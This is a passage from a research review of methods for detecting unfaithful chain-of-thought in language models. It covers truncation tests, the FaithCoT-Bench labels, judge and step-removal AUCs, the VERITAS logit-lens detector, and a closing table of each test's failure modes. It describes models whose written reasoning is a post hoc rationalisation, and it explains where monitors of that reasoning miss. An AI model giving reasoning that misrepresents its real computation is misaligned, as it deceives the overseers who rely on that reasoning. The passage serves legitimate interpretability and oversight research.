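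The experiment has the usual limits of forced answering. The smaller model's accuracy dips after the fourth step, perhaps because it gave partial results as answers. The experiment also counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that committed early to a wrong one. Both models are small and solved only about half the problems even with the whole chain. The result is good evidence against the answer-first pattern for these models on these problems, and it agrees with what Kudo and colleagues found for chained equations. It can't be extended to a model that solves such problems within its layers.

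### Checking detectors against labels

Researchers could check both timing measures and text-based tests against a reliable set of faithful and unfaithful chains. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known set, with over 1,000 chains by four models on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled every chain independently, discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

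The experts marked 41.66% of the unfaithful chains as post hoc, but they saw only text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, so they rely on visible signs. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, but a model that does two sums in one pass will skip a step in its text even if it hasn't settled the final answer early. High agreement shows that the experts applied the same criteria, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer first in the chains they called post hoc.

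They scored eleven detectors by F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. A language model that judged the whole chain scored between 42 and 79, depending on the questions and the model that wrote the chains. The truncation test scored between 11 and 63, and random guessing between 10 and 47. Unsurprisingly, the judge did best here, since it reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar signs.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that the faithfulness labels are closely tied to whether the answer is right. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful chains end in a wrong answer. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful gives an AUC of 0.696, although a real detector wouldn't have the answer key. The table compares a judge with a step-removal score, the average change in the answer's probability when researchers delete one step.

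| Detector | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the score tends to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. Among chains with right answers, deleting a step changed the probability by an average of 0.405 when experts had judged the chain unfaithful and 0.230 when they had judged it faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can rebuild a missing step, while a rationalisation depends more on its wording.

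That may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the experts' labels. If an answer was fixed before the model wrote the steps, deleting a step should hardly affect it. Either the experts mislabeled many chains as post hoc, or step removal mostly detects sentences that state the answer, as in Garcia's experiments. The benchmark can't show which explanation is correct.

One of their experiments started from a known order of events. They told seven models to answer first and reason afterwards, and trained probes to recognise the resulting hidden states. The probes did not pick out the chains that the experts had called unfaithful, whether the answers were right or wrong. Probes trained on undisclosed hints did transfer, but only for some models and question types. Models may reason backwards differently when told to than when they do so spontaneously, but the result does not support the idea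 that the experts' labels track the order of events.

### A detector that follows both layers and progress

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS that comes closer to a timing method. It uses a variant of the logit lens:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_t^{(\ell)})\big).$$

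The added matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ usually affects the last layer, at the same token and later ones. The readout therefore accounts for the layers that the ordinary logit lens skips.

The researchers divide each chain into five equal parts. For each layer and part, they average the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses. They then compare pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question to find the words whose directions best separate the two. A simple classifier classifies a new chain based on which of these words register, where they register, and how the pattern changes across layers and parts.

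The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of faithful chains that a method classifies correctly and the share of unfaithful chains that it classifies correctly. Guessing therefore scores 0.5. The hidden states come from Qwen3-4B.

| Chains | VERITAS | Truncation test | Small model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 0.852 | 0.537 | 0.581 |
| AQuA | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.673 |
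| LogiQA | 0.719 | 0.695 | 0.606 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.571 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 0.641 | 0.505 | 0.444 |

VERITAS does best throughout, but the judge it was compared with is weak. On the four sets from FaithCoT-Bench, VERITAS has an average AUC of 0.765. The GPT-4o-mini judge in *Two Regimes* reached 0.782 on the pooled chains without access to hidden states. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different procedures.

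BonaFide contains only chains that followed a misleading hint, and labels them faithful if they admit relying on it. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the admission, which limits what these scores mean. The words that best separated faithful from unfaithful chains included "text", "provided" and "statement", which would fit a chain that discusses what the prompt supplied.

The hidden states also mostly come from a model that didn't write the chain. Wang and colleagues fed every finished chain through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, but the chains came from many models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The chosen words registered most strongly around layers 22 and 23 in faithful chains and near layer 17 in unfaithful ones. This difference may help to classify text, but it can't show when the model that wrote the chain had its answer.

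Timing signals can also be a poor standard for training. In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reward models for steadily reducing their uncertainty about the answer as they reason, and treat an early collapse in uncertainty as a warning sign. Their score also penalises uncertainty that barely changes, so a model that recalls an easy answer at once and stays sure of it would lose points. They aim only for text that is logical, grounded in evidence and consistent with its answer, which they distinguish from text that reflects the computation behind the answer.

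### The tests side by side

In this table, a false positive is a result that suggests post hoc reasoning when the answer wasn't yet fixed. A false negative is a result that suggests the answer was still open when it was already fixed.

| Test | What researchers change | What it reveals about time | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Remove the end of the chain | When the model can first answer if forced | The model works out the answer only after the cut | The model gives a partial result although it holds the answer |
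| Inserted mistake, rest rewritten | One sentence, then everything after it | Whether the answer is still open at that sentence | The model notices and corrects the mistake | The new ending changes the answer by chance |
| Corrupted step, rest kept | One part of a finished chain | Little, since the model is reading and not writing | The model copies the answer from an intact line | The corrupted part contains the answer line |
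| Filler | Replace the whole chain with dots | Whether the model can answer without text | The model can answer directly but normally uses its steps | The dots confuse the model |
| Bias or hint | Add a cue to the question | Nothing directly | The hint shapes the steps one by one, unmentioned | The model mentions the hint but had already chosen |
| Expert or model as judge | Nothing | Only what the wording suggests | The model skips a step in writing that it carried out in its layers | A fluent rationalisation reads like real work |
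| Detector trained on labels | Nothing | Nothing beyond what the labels contain | It repeats the labellers' mistakes | It misses cases that the labellers missed |
| Probe or logit lens | Nothing | When a result becomes readable | The early answer is a guess, or the model never uses it | The readout is too weak to find the answer |
| Patching or steering | Hidden states | Whether an early state can change the outcome | The change forces an answer the model would have left open | A second copy of the answer survives |
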